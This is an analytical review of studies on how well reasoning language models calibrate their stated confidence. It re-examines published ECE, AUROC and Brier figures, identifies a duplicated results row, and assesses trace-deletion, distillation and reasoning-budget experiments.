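Some of the reasoning models' wins were small. R1-Distill's gain in AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.013, but AUROC varied by about 0.02 when the researchers drew different samples of questions. The gain disappeared when R1-Distill chose its words with some randomness, as its developers recommend, instead of always taking the most probable one. Its ECE was still lower, at 0.070 against 0.129 for the model without reasoning.

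In the three exceptions, the instruct model had the higher AUROC. Two involve GLM-4 on mathematics, and the third involves the EXAONE family on the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA. The researchers attribute them to the multiple-choice format. When an overconfident instruct model works out an answer and finds it among the options, it tends to give a confidence of 95%. If the answer isn't there, it picks the closest option and gives 85%. A missing answer is a good sign of a mistake, so even these two confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well.

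The researchers call this advantage unearned, which is a reasonable criticism for open-ended questions, where there would be no options to reveal the mistake. They also suggest that using only two levels raises AUROC in itself, but this isn't generally true. Splitting one level into several raises AUROC if the new levels are in the right order and lowers it if they are in the wrong one. If a reasoning model lost AUROC by making finer distinctions, those distinctions must have been misleading on balance.

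### A duplicated row

The count of 33 leaves out ECE on the multiple-choice sets, which the paper gives in an appendix. Including it adds a fourth exception and lowers the count to 32 of 36, because R1-Distill's ECE on MMLU-Pro mathematics was 0.105, compared with 0.094 for the instruct model.

A more serious problem is that two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, have identical results on all six question sets. All 24 figures for accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC agree to three decimal places. Different models would not produce this by chance, so one row is almost certainly a copy of the other. The May 2025 version of *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* does not mention the match, and the abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings still claims better calibration in 33 of 36 settings.

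The figures may well belong to QwQ. In supplementary tests with other ways of stating confidence, Qwen3's accuracy on TriviaQA was 74.2%, compared with 76.8% in the main table. This is only weak evidence, because other models' accuracy also shifted a little between formats. Whichever row is the copy, removing it leaves 30 comparisons. None of the exceptions involves either model, so the reasoning models do better on every measure in 26 of the 30, or 27 by the paper's own count. The 30 comparisons are also not independent. R1-Distill and another reasoning model, OR1-Preview, are compared with the same instruct model on the same questions, and OR1-Preview is R1-Distill with more training.

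The duplication matters most for the researchers' argument that reasoning itself improves calibration. They support it with Qwen3, a single model that can run with its long reasoning on or off and so offers the cleanest comparison in the study. The supplementary tests supply separate figures, so the conclusion about Qwen3 doesn't depend on the suspicious row. When the models chose a verbal category without seeing its probability range, switching on Qwen3's long reasoning lowered ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 on TriviaQA and from 0.370 to 0.246 on NonambigQA. AUROC rose from 0.673 to 0.778 on TriviaQA and from 0.600 to 0.710 on NonambigQA, while accuracy rose by less than three percentage points on each.

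Another supplementary test shows that the results depend greatly on how a model states its confidence. Four pairs of models wrote any probability they liked instead of choosing a category, again on the two factual sets. AUROC was higher for the reasoning model in all eight comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.15. ECE improved in five, hardly changed in two and clearly worsened in one, from 0.217 for GLM-4 to 0.306 for GLM-Z1. Long reasoning thus made freely chosen probabilities better at separating correct from incorrect answers, but it did not reliably reduce overconfidence.

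### From instruct models to distilled and RL-trained ones

Developers train some reasoning models to imitate the reasoning traces of a stronger model, which is called distillation, and others with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful outputs. Zeng and colleagues compared both kinds with instruct models to see whether each training method affects calibration.

At 32 billion parameters, they used Qwen2.5-Instruct, R1-Distill and Skywork-OR1. Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill after further reinforcement learning on mathematics, so those two models allow a before-and-after comparison. DeepSeek built R1-Distill on the base model and not on Qwen2.5-Instruct, so comparing R1-Distill with Qwen2.5-Instruct is not a before-and-after test. The researchers also tested a similar trio with 14 billion parameters and a much larger pair, the instruct model DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

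They told the model to reason step by step and give an answer with a confidence between 0% and 100%, but not to evaluate its own thinking. R1-Distill rarely evaluated its thinking in the previous study, even though that study's prompt included this instruction, so written self-evaluation probably had little effect on its results here.

The next table compares the three 32-billion-parameter models on four reasoning benchmarks. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA contain graduate-level questions, and the LiveBench questions are logic puzzles. Each cell lists values for the instruct, distilled and RL-trained models, in that order.

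| Benchmark | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 9.7 → 65.7 → 51.3 | 0.752 → 0.240 → 0.183 | 0.85 → 0.90 → 0.70 | 0.695 → 0.813 → 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 39.4 → 62.6 → 63.6 | 0.411 → 0.217 → 0.174 | 0.81 → 0.84 → 0.81 | 0.603 → 0.798 → 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA | 31.2 → 48.1 → 50.4 | 0.446 → 0.352 → 0.298 | 0.76 → 0.83 → 0.80 | 0.644 → 0.659 → 0.665 |
| LiveBench | 42.7 → 73.3 → 84.7 | 0.472 → 0.152 → 0.074 | 0.90 → 0.89 → 0.92 | 0.556 → 0.777 → 0.876 |

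ECE falls at every step. Zeng and colleagues conclude that distillation improves calibration on reasoning tasks and that reinforcement learning improves it further, even in fields that the RL training didn't cover. The column that adds accuracy to ECE gives a reason to doubt part of their conclusion.

### How much of the gain is accuracy

Suppose a model is overconfident in every bin. Then ECE is simply the difference between its average confidence and its accuracy, and one can recover the average confidence by adding the two published figures:

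$$\text{average confidence} = \text{accuracy} + \text{ECE}$$

On AIME, adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 0.85 for the instruct model (0.097 + 0.752) and 0.90 for the distilled one (0.657 + 0.240). If some bins were underconfident, the true averages would be lower. The distilled model was slightly more confident than the instruct model and right far more often, so the whole fall in ECE came from accuracy. Assigning 90% confidence to every one of the distilled model's answers would give an ECE of 0.243, almost the same as the model's actual 0.240.

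The same is true of most of the table. The distilled model was more confident than the instruct model on GPQA-Diamond and SuperGPQA, and about equally confident on LiveBench. At 14 billion parameters, reinforcement learning seems to have affected ECE only by changing accuracy. The sum of accuracy and ECE differs by about 0.01 or less between the distilled model and the RL-trained one on all four benchmarks, so average confidence barely changed while accuracy moved closer to it.

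The lower ECE still has some value. A model that always gives 90% confidence misleads users less often when it is right 66% of the time than when it is right 10% of the time. But the improvement would disappear on harder questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that ECE fell as accuracy rose in four reasoning models across five benchmarks. The correlation between the two was −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

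AUROC is better evidence, since a model can't raise it merely by being right more often at the same confidence. On AIME, it rose from 0.695 to 0.813 with distillation, but the 0.695 is uncertain because the instruct model was right in only about 29 of 300 attempts, five at each of 60 questions. AUROC rose more on GPQA-Diamond and LiveBench, by about 0.20 and 0.22, and starting accuracy there was less extreme. It rose by only 0.015 on SuperGPQA, which is by far the largest of the four sets, with 1,500 different questions. The distilled model was right much more often on that set, but it was hardly better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

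In the table, Skywork-OR1 has a lower ECE and a much higher AUROC than R1-Distill on AIME even though it was right less often, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. Average confidence must have fallen from about 0.90 for R1-Distill to 0.70 for Skywork-OR1. Two things weaken what would otherwise be strong evidence that reinforcement learning can improve calibration. It is odd for further training on mathematics to reduce accuracy in a mathematics competition, so something else may have differed between the runs, and no other benchmark shows a drop in confidence of that size.

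The same test shows more convincingly that reasoning models were less overconfident on the factual questions in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. On NonambigQA, adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Instruct and 0.69 for R1-Distill, whose accuracy was slightly lower. For the GLM pair, average confidence was about 0.89 for the non-reasoning model and 0.78 for the reasoning model.

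### Factual questions and the willingness to answer

Zeng and colleagues got a different result on factual questions. They used SimpleQA, a set of short, very difficult questions, and FreshQA, which includes questions with false premises. On SimpleQA, ECE was 0.623 for Qwen2.5-Instruct at 32 billion parameters, 0.702 for R1-Distill and 0.624 for Skywork-OR1. AUROC stayed between 0.611 and 0.615, so reasoning did not help separate right answers from wrong ones. On FreshQA, ECE rose and fell in a similar way, but AUROC increased from 0.732 for Qwen2.5-Instruct to 0.769 for R1-Distill and 0.789 for Skywork-OR1.

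These ECE figures cover only the questions that a model attempted, and the models differed widely in how often they did so. The next table counts the responses across both sets that contained no attempt at an answer, such as "I don't know."

| Size | Instruct | Distilled | RL-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
| 32 billion | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 | – | 81 |

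Declining to answer is a way of expressing low confidence. The smaller reasoning models had almost stopped declining, and they got most of the additional questions they attempted wrong. On the questions that only the reasoning model attempted, R1-Distill at 32 billion parameters got 3.7% right. Its ECE on them was 0.717, which implies an average confidence of about 75%. DeepSeek-R1 was also badly overconfident, though less so, with 11.4% right and an average confidence of about 49%.

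The instruct models tended to skip hard questions, which also makes them look better in a simple comparison of ECE. To correct for this, the researchers looked at questions that all the models of a given size had attempted. At 32 billion parameters, the three models had almost the same accuracy, between 17.1% and 17.5%, so differences in ECE must come from confidence. ECE was 0.591 for the instruct model, 0.640 for the distilled model and 0.600 for the RL-trained model. Distillation thus made the model about five percentage points more overconfident, and the RL-trained model was nearly back at the instruct model's level. In the large DeepSeek models, ECE fell instead, from 0.496 in DeepSeek-V3 to 0.317 in DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy rose from 27.5% to 34.6%, so average confidence must have dropped from about 0.77 to 0.66.

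Question difficulty partly explains why R1-Distill looked better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct on factual questions in one study and worse in the other. Both models got over 70% of the TriviaQA questions right, but only about 17% of the hard questions they both attempted in Zeng and colleagues' study. R1-Distill seldom stated a confidence below 55% on TriviaQA. If it never went below 55% on questions it gets right 17% of the time, its ECE would be at least 0.38, even if it was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. A model that lowers its confidence from 90% to 75% when in doubt can look well calibrated on moderately hard questions and badly calibrated on very hard ones.

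How models are asked for their confidence probably matters too. Zeng and colleagues let the models write any percentage, as did a supplementary test in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. In that test, R1-Distill's ECE on NonambigQA was no better than the instruct model's (0.380 against 0.374), but its AUROC was higher (0.770 against 0.672). This is roughly the pattern on FreshQA. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, since in both of them long reasoning improved the ranking of answers more than the level of confidence when models could choose their own numbers. SimpleQA is the clear exception, plausibly because a model that never learned a fact has nothing useful to reason about.

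The drop in "I don't know" answers may be due more to how developers train open reasoning models than to reasoning itself. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison by Wei and colleagues in which OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was better calibrated than GPT-4o on factual questions and also declined to answer more of them.

### Comparisons between commercial models

The comparison between o1 and GPT-4o is uncontrolled because OpenAI did not build them as a matched pair that differs only in reasoning. The difference in calibration could come from the training data, the size of the models or the instructions about when to decline. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 has a milder version of this problem because, as Zeng and colleagues point out, R1 is not simply V3 with reinforcement learning added.

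Mei and colleagues tested only reasoning models, all from late 2024 and early 2025, so their results don't isolate the effect of reasoning on calibration. The four models typically stated a confidence above 85%, even when they were wrong. They looked well calibrated on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions from 2018, where they were nearly always right. They did much worse on GPQA and SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest ECE overall, although DeepSeek-R1 did better on two of the five benchmarks. Claude was also the most accurate, by about two percentage points over DeepSeek-R1, so the accuracy confound applies to this ranking too. Claude's correlation between accuracy and ECE was weaker, which is some evidence that its confidence responded to difficulty. But each correlation is based on only five points and measures how consistently ECE falls as accuracy rises, not how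 steeply.

Asking these models to think step by step barely changed their accuracy or calibration, because they already reason before answering. Comparing results with and without reasoning therefore requires a model such as Qwen3, whose long reasoning can be switched off, or published versions of the same model from before and after its reasoning training.

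## Which parts of the reasoning improve calibration

The comparisons in the previous section can't separate the effect of a model thinking about the question from that of it thinking about itself. A more direct test is to delete part of one model's reasoning and ask for its confidence again. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* reports several such experiments on two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and NonambigQA.

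### Stopping the reasoning early

The researchers cut each reasoning trace at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and made the model immediately answer and state its confidence at each cut. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models' Brier score, where lower is better, fell steadily as more of the trace was kept. The instruct models had their best Brier score before any reasoning and a worse one with the full trace.

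Linear fits to the scores show the same difference. On TriviaQA, each further tenth of the reasoning raised AUROC by about 0.008 and lowered ECE by about 0.007 in R1-Distill, and raised AUROC by about 0.026 and lowered ECE by about 0.016 in GLM-Z1. Most of the instruct models' trends were not statistically significant, and the significant ones showed calibration getting worse. Better accuracy explains only part of the reasoning models' improvement. GLM-Z1's accuracy rose by about nine percentage points over the whole trace while its ECE fell by about sixteen, so it must also have become less confident on average.

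The prompt put the self-assessment last, so an improvement that starts early suggests that working on the question contributed. But a model can also evaluate itself before the final assessment. In the paper's main example, R1-Distill was asked who set up the council of 500 in ancient Athens, and it gave the right answer, Cleisthenes, at every point where its reasoning was cut off. Its confidence rose when it recalled a supporting fact, fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Its confidence was highest after it wrote that it didn't think it was mixing up any details, which is a judgment about its own memory.

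Cutting the reasoning off early may also exaggerate how much reasoning improves calibration. A reasoning model has learned to think at length before it answers, so its confidence may be unusually poorly calibrated when it doesn't reason first.

### Deleting parts of the trace

For the next experiment, the researchers edited the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in three ways. In one version, they deleted the self-assessment at the end, including the sentence they had inserted to start it. In another, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 removed or rephrased expressions of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In the third, GPT-4.1 rewrote the reasoning to lead directly to the final answer, without alternatives or backtracking. R1-Distill then gave an answer and a confidence based on the edited trace.

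| Trace | TriviaQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC | NonambigQA: accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.157 | 0.782 | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.241 | 0.749 |
| No final self-assessment | 72.2% | 0.063 | 0.166 | 0.763 | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.247 | 0.718 |
| No phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.154 | 0.837 | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.263 | 0.784 |
| No alternatives or backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.179 | 0.734 | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.320 | 0.728 |
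| No reasoning | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.206 | 0.689 | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.365 | 0.618 |

To see how much each deletion matters, one can divide the loss it causes by the total gain from reasoning:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{score after deletion} - \text{score with complete trace}}{\text{score without reasoning} - \text{score with complete trace}}$$

For the self-assessment and the Brier score on TriviaQA, the share is (0.166 − 0.157) / (0.206 − 0.157), or about 18%. The next table gives all the shares. A negative share means the deletion improved the score.

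| Deleted | Brier: TriviaQA | Brier: NonambigQA | AUROC: TriviaQA | AUROC: NonambigQA | ECE: TriviaQA | ECE: NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final self-assessment | 18% | 5% | 20% | 24% | 19% | −5% |
| Phrases of doubt | −6% | 18% | −59% | −27% | 62% | 41% |
| Alternatives and backtracking | 45% | 64% | 52% | 16% | 110% | 89% |

Deleting the self-assessment never removed more than about a quarter of the gain, and on NonambigQA it slightly improved ECE. Deleting the alternatives worsened the Brier score and ECE much more. The researchers conclude that calibration improves mainly because the model thinks slowly about the question, as the exploration hypothesis also predicts. The only contrary result is AUROC on NonambigQA, which was lower without the self-assessment (0.718) than without the alternatives (0.728).

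However, the deletions overlap. GPT-4.1 received only the text before the self-assessment, so the versions it edited apparently lacked the self-assessment too. Its instructions for removing alternatives also told it to delete expressions of doubt. The version without alternatives therefore lacked the self-assessment and the expressions of doubt as well, so its shares overstate what the alternatives contribute on their own.

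A fairer estimate compares that version with the one that lacks only the self-assessment and the doubts. The Brier score worsens from 0.154 to 0.179 on TriviaQA and from 0.263 to 0.320 on NonambigQA. These differences are about half of the total gain on both datasets, and the share is similar for ECE. Exploring alternatives still looks like the most important component, but it accounts for less of the gain than the table suggests.

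The straightened traces made the model more confident than no reasoning did, so a one-sided argument for an answer evidently raises confidence in it. Average confidence on TriviaQA, estimated by adding accuracy to ECE as in the previous section, was about 0.77 with the complete trace, 0.85 with no reasoning and 0.89 with the straightened trace.

This may partly be a product of the editing. GPT-4.1 had access to each trace's final answer and kept only what supported it. With the contrary evidence removed, the trace may differ from what a model would write if it had never considered alternatives. The editing also made the traces much shorter (one published example went from five paragraphs to three brief ones), so the experiment can't separate the effect of exploration from the effect of length.

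Deleting the self-assessment had a small enough effect that chance could explain some of it. The deletion worsened R1-Distill's Brier score by 0.009 on TriviaQA and 0.006 on NonambigQA, while the score's standard deviation across new samples of questions was 0.006 and 0.010. The complete and edited traces cover the same questions, so the difference between their scores should vary less than either score alone, but the paper doesn't report how much. The clearest sign that self-assessment helped is the 0.031 drop in AUROC on NonambigQA, where AUROC's standard deviation was 0.009.

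These results also come from factual questions and a single model, R1-Distill, which rarely assesses its own answers. Self-assessment might matter more in a model that does it often, or in mathematics, where rereading a solution can expose an error. R1-Distill still stated its confidence after every deletion, so the experiment measures only the contribution of written self-evaluation, not of any that happens internally.

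Podolak and Verma also offer some support for the importance of alternatives. They used the same model, but their prompt told it to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, so the gains from longer reasoning can't be credited to either kind of thought alone. However, a second model in their study, which almost matched R1-Distill's AUROC, based its confidence on the alternatives. It listed the candidate answers in R1-Distill's reasoning trace and predicted which one R1-Distill would choose. The more evenly its prediction was spread over the candidates, the less confident it was. It also read the expressions of doubt in the trace, which may have influenced its prediction.

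Wang and colleagues prompted models to give a probability for every possible answer, and tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Calibration became clearly worse when they dropped the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 afterwards sometimes gave even better calibration on hard tasks, but it lowered AUROC, especially on open-ended questions. So some of the improvement in calibration comes from making the probabilities add up to 1, while AUROC seems to benefit from the model comparing the answers with each other.

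### Are phrases of doubt self-evaluation?

The estimate that self-evaluation provides 5–18% of the gain in Brier score covers only the final self-assessment, but much of the earlier reasoning also looks like self-evaluation. In one of the paper's examples, the model has to name the country whose highest order is the Order of the Elephant. After the researchers cut the self-assessment, the trace still contained "I'm fairly confident" and a worry about confusing this order with another. They found explicit reasoning about confidence in only four of the 100 such traces they inspected, so they must have used a narrower definition.

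Counting every phrase of doubt as self-evaluation raises self-evaluation's share of the ECE improvement from 19% to 62% on TriviaQA and from −5% to 41% on NonambigQA. But on both datasets, AUROC was higher without the doubts than with the complete trace. Under this broad definition, written self-evaluation brings the overall level of confidence closer to the model's accuracy but makes confidence less reliable for ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

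Errors in the level of confidence matter less than errors in the ranking of answers, because a user can correct only the level. Without phrases of doubt in its trace, R1-Distill stated either 95% or 65% confidence for almost every TriviaQA answer. If it had used only those two levels, the published scores would imply that it gave 95% to about 62% of its answers and that about 94% of these were right, compared with only about 38% of the answers given 65%. A user who knew this could read "65%" as 38%, which would lower the Brier score from 0.154 to about 0.12. With the complete trace, the Brier score was 0.157, and the same kind of correction would probably help much less because the ECE was already only 0.042.

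When GPT-4.1 deleted the model's comments on itself, it also often turned guesses into facts. For example, the model had written that the Order of the Elephant "might be" one of Denmark's orders, and GPT-4.1 changed this to say that it was. A model that reads such falsely certain text becomes overconfident, as one would expect. A model that avoided self-evaluation could still write that the evidence for Denmark is weak.

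Some of the deleted phrases are about the question rather than the model. "Maybe it's from another country" introduces an alternative, and "I think it's Denmark" often just means "probably Denmark". One workable test is whether a sentence can be rewritten as a claim about the question without losing meaning. "Maybe Sweden" can become "Sweden is another candidate", but "I might be mixing it up with another order" can't be rewritten this way because it is about the model's memory. By this test, the true contribution of self-evaluation lies somewhere between the narrow and broad estimates, but the experiment doesn't show where.

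Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue for the broader definition in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*. They distinguish carrying out the steps of a solution from expressing uncertainty about one's own reasoning, with phrases such as "Wait, is that correct?" They argue that a model's internal doubt can't influence its later reasoning until it appears in the text. That claim is too strong, because the later steps of a standard language model can draw directly on internal states from earlier ones.

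Their experiment does show that written doubt can change the outcome. They cut off failed solutions to maths problems part of the way through, added a short expression of doubt and let the model continue, which rescued around 15% of them. When they cut the solutions near the end and added nothing, almost none recovered. Only about 24% of the doubts that reasoning models raised without a visible error concerned a path that was actually wrong. That figure doesn't show whether the doubts were better than chance, which depends on how often the paths were wrong overall. Some of these doubts were also arithmetic checks, such as whether 2,023 is 7 times 17 squared, which are object-level reasoning.

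*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) gives another reason not to measure self-evaluation by counting words such as "wait" and "but". Three models began sentences with these words about as often after settling on an answer as before, so the words may appear even when a model is no longer reconsidering its answer.

Hedging and checking phrases can still help predict whether an answer is right. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) counted hedging and checking words in the output of seven reasoning models on three benchmarks. Traces without any hedging led to a right answer 96% of the time, compared with roughly 80% overall. The ratio of hedging to checking words had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as the models' stated confidence (0.745). Yet deleting such phrases improved R1-Distill's ranking of its answers, possibly because the alternatives left in the trace carry much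 of the same information and R1-Distill makes poor use of its own hedges.

Hedges may also indicate hard questions better than they indicate bad attempts. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compares attempts at the same question, which removes differences in difficulty. Acknowledging uncertainty was almost unrelated to whether a reasoning model's attempt was right (a difference of +0.01), and for instruct models it was slightly associated with wrong attempts (−0.09). Self-correction was associated with right answers (+0.27 for reasoning models and +0.08 for instruct models), as were well-calibrated statements of confidence (+0.31 for reasoning models). But a statement presumably counts as well-calibrated only if its confidence suits the quality of the reasoning, so some association with right answers would be unsurprising.

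### Teaching instruct models by example

If slow thinking itself improves calibration, instruct models should benefit from imitating it. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* tested this by giving three instruct models three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning on other TriviaQA questions. Without further training, the models' Brier score, ECE and AUROC all improved on both sets of questions.

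The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The paper compares the results with its supplementary two-turn test, but all three models did better in the main experiment, which used a single turn. The table shows both baselines.

| Model and questions | Brier: two turns | Brier: one turn | Brier: with examples | AUROC: two turns | AUROC: one turn | AUROC: with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
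| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.192 | 0.176 | 0.167 | 0.714 | 0.769 | 0.784 |
| Qwen2.5, NonambigQA | 0.321 | 0.303 | 0.290 | 0.658 | 0.720 | 0.696 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.180 | 0.137 | 0.126 | 0.631 | 0.675 | 0.796 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.347 | 0.269 | 0.218 | 0.573 | 0.643 | 0.715 |
| EXAONE, TriviaQA | 0.183 | 0.178 | 0.165 | 0.712 | 0.749 | 0.798 |
| EXAONE, NonambigQA | 0.331 | 0.302 | 0.282 | 0.670 | 0.721 | 0.759 |

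Against the stronger baseline, the gains in Brier score are smaller, most clearly for GLM-4, and Qwen2.5 has a lower AUROC on NonambigQA. The examples still give better results in the other comparisons, including all six for ECE. Accuracy changes by only a few percentage points in either direction, so the improvement comes mostly from the confidence estimates.

This experiment shows that a model can get much of the benefit without special training. The abstract in the NeurIPS proceedings also describes it as "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the gains, but R1-Distill's reasoning contains alternatives, hedges and comments on the model's own memory, and the instruct models could have benefited from imitating any of these. The researchers would have needed control examples with equally long but linear reasoning to isolate slow thinking, and examples with the self-evaluation removed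 to isolate object-level reasoning.

### Training a model without a self-assessment

Deleting text from a finished trace can't show how a model would perform if it had never learned to write a self-assessment. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B to write an answer and then an analysis of its confidence. They calculated the confidence from the relative probability of two special tokens after the analysis, and trained that probability directly to match whether the answer was right.

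Leaving out the written analysis hardly changed ECE in mathematics (0.094 with it and 0.096 without), much as removing R1-Distill's self-assessment hardly changed it on NonambigQA. In mathematics, AUROC fell from 0.933 to 0.902 and accuracy from 75.3% to 70.9%. The Brier score rose from 0.088 to 0.107, but the drop in accuracy can explain this, since the part of the score that depends only on accuracy rose by 0.020. Accuracy also fell in programming.

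Fan and colleagues suggest that reasoning about confidence improves a model's answers as well as its confidence estimates. This reasoning comes after the answer, so it can't have corrected it, and any gain in accuracy must have come through training. They trained each version only once for this comparison, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

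## Whether longer reasoning helps

R1-Distill's confidence estimates became more accurate as its reasoning went on, so a larger reasoning budget (more text or effort before the answer) might improve them further. Several groups have tested this by giving a model the same questions at different budgets. These experiments test whether more thought of any sort is worth the extra compute, but they can't separate the effect of reasoning about the question from that of self-evaluation.

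Depending on the model, researchers set the reasoning budget with an effort level, such as low, medium or high, or with a limit on the number of tokens. Hiremath and Hiremath instead used prompt instructions, such as telling the model not to show its intermediate reasoning. These instructions control what a model writes but not necessarily how much it computes.

### More confident and better calibrated

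Mei and colleagues conclude that reasoning models become even more overconfident with deeper reasoning. They ran o3-mini at OpenAI's three effort levels and gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet token limits meant to match. But averaged over the two models, accuracy and calibration both improved overall with effort, as they acknowledge. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. On StrategyQA, an easier set, neither changed much. On SimpleQA, which has very hard factual questions, ECE rose clearly and accuracy improved only a little.

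The GPQA result shows that a model can become more confident and better calibrated at the same time. If the two figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it rose by 10.8 − 5.5 = 5.3 points, about half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, confidence also rose, but accuracy did not rise as much. So a larger budget seems to raise confidence whether or not the extra reasoning improves the answers.

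This may be partly because models rarely express low confidence, so their stated confidence can seldom show that extra reasoning led nowhere. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to mathematics problems from three small models. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values, for wrong answers as well as right ones, and fell below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses.

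The main evidence for growing overconfidence comes from questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these, ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude between low and high effort. But accuracy is zero in every bin, so the formula for ECE reduces to average confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|0-\text{conf}_m\bigr| = \text{average confidence}$$

o3-mini therefore became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong after longer reasoning. This is a hazard for anyone who uses confidence to decide which answers to check. But it doesn't measure overall calibration, because any increase in confidence counts as a loss when the questions are chosen because the model got them wrong. If confidence in right answers also rose by 7 points, the model would rank its answers as well as before. AUROC would have shown this, but Mei and colleagues did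 not measure it.

They also report that at higher effort, more answers fell into the 90–95% confidence range and fewer of those answers were right. Doubtful answers may have moved up into that range, and sound answers may also have moved out of it, to 95–100%. Only the first would be a fault. At higher effort the models more often failed to give an answer in the required format, especially on GPQA, so the scored answers were not exactly the same at each level.

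Mei and colleagues compare the increase in confidence on unchanged errors to a finding about people, who tend to report more confidence when they have had more time to think, even if their answer stays the same. The difference between the two models suggests that the tendency isn't fixed, but two models are too few to show whether it depends on training, size or how each company implements the budget.

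### Guessing the experts' confidence

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, go further and report that larger budgets consistently impair calibration. They used statements from Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reports, which the reports' authors had labeled as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had models guess the missing label. This does not measure a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that guesses "high" is making a claim about the scientific evidence, and it may be quite unsure of its guess. A model that labels half the statements correctly and gives each label 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the usual sense.

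The test has other limits, starting with its size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best reasoning model without access to search, labelled 48.7% of 300 statements correctly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model that the paper lists as non-reasoning, managed 45.0%. The 95% margin of sampling error on the first figure is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.487 \times 0.513}{300}} \approx 0.057,$$

or about 6 points either way, and the margin on the second is nearly the same. The difference of 3.7 points amounts to 11 statements. Because both models labelled the same statements, a paired test could in principle detect a difference this small, but only if there were no more than about 30 statements that one model got right and the other got wrong. That would be surprisingly close agreement between two models that are each wrong more than half the time. Changing the format alone had an effect of similar size. When Gemini 2.5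 Pro labelled all 300 statements in a single prompt, its accuracy was 45.3%.

Lacombe and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash between 0 and 24,576 tokens for reasoning. Accuracy on the IPCC statements was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum, so it did not decline consistently as the budget grew. The early gain of ten statements could easily be chance. The later dip is larger and may be real, although picking the lowest result from many budgets exaggerates its size.

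A second set of labels gives better evidence that reasoning hurt. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) classifies substances and other exposures by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer, and the researchers collected 1,053 of these classifications. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 66.9% right without reasoning, 62.4% once it started to reason and 62.2% with the maximum budget. If the test used all 1,053, a difference of more than about 4 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper describes accuracy at the maximum budget as slightly above the baseline on both sets, but in the published figures it is level with the baseline for the IPCC and below it for IARC.

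Reasoning also made the guessed labels more overconfident relative to the experts' own. The researchers turned the labels into numbers, with low as 0 and very high as 3. On the IPCC statements, Flash's average was 6% too high without reasoning and 21.3% too high with 384 tokens. On the IARC set, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% with 320 tokens. Those budgets are less than 2% of the maximum, so the figures show only the effect of a little reasoning. They suggest that reasoning about a claim may lead a model to rate it as better supported than the experts do. R1-Distill's confidence behaved similarly when its trace contained only arguments for one answer.

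Access to web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues infer that models lack evidence more than they lack reasoning ability, but the searches could also have found the answers themselves. The dataset was built from sentences in public IPCC reports, where the confidence label appears in brackets at the end of each sentence. The paper reports no test that blocked those reports or reworded the statements, so its results don't show how much of the gain came from weighing evidence and how much from looking up the label.

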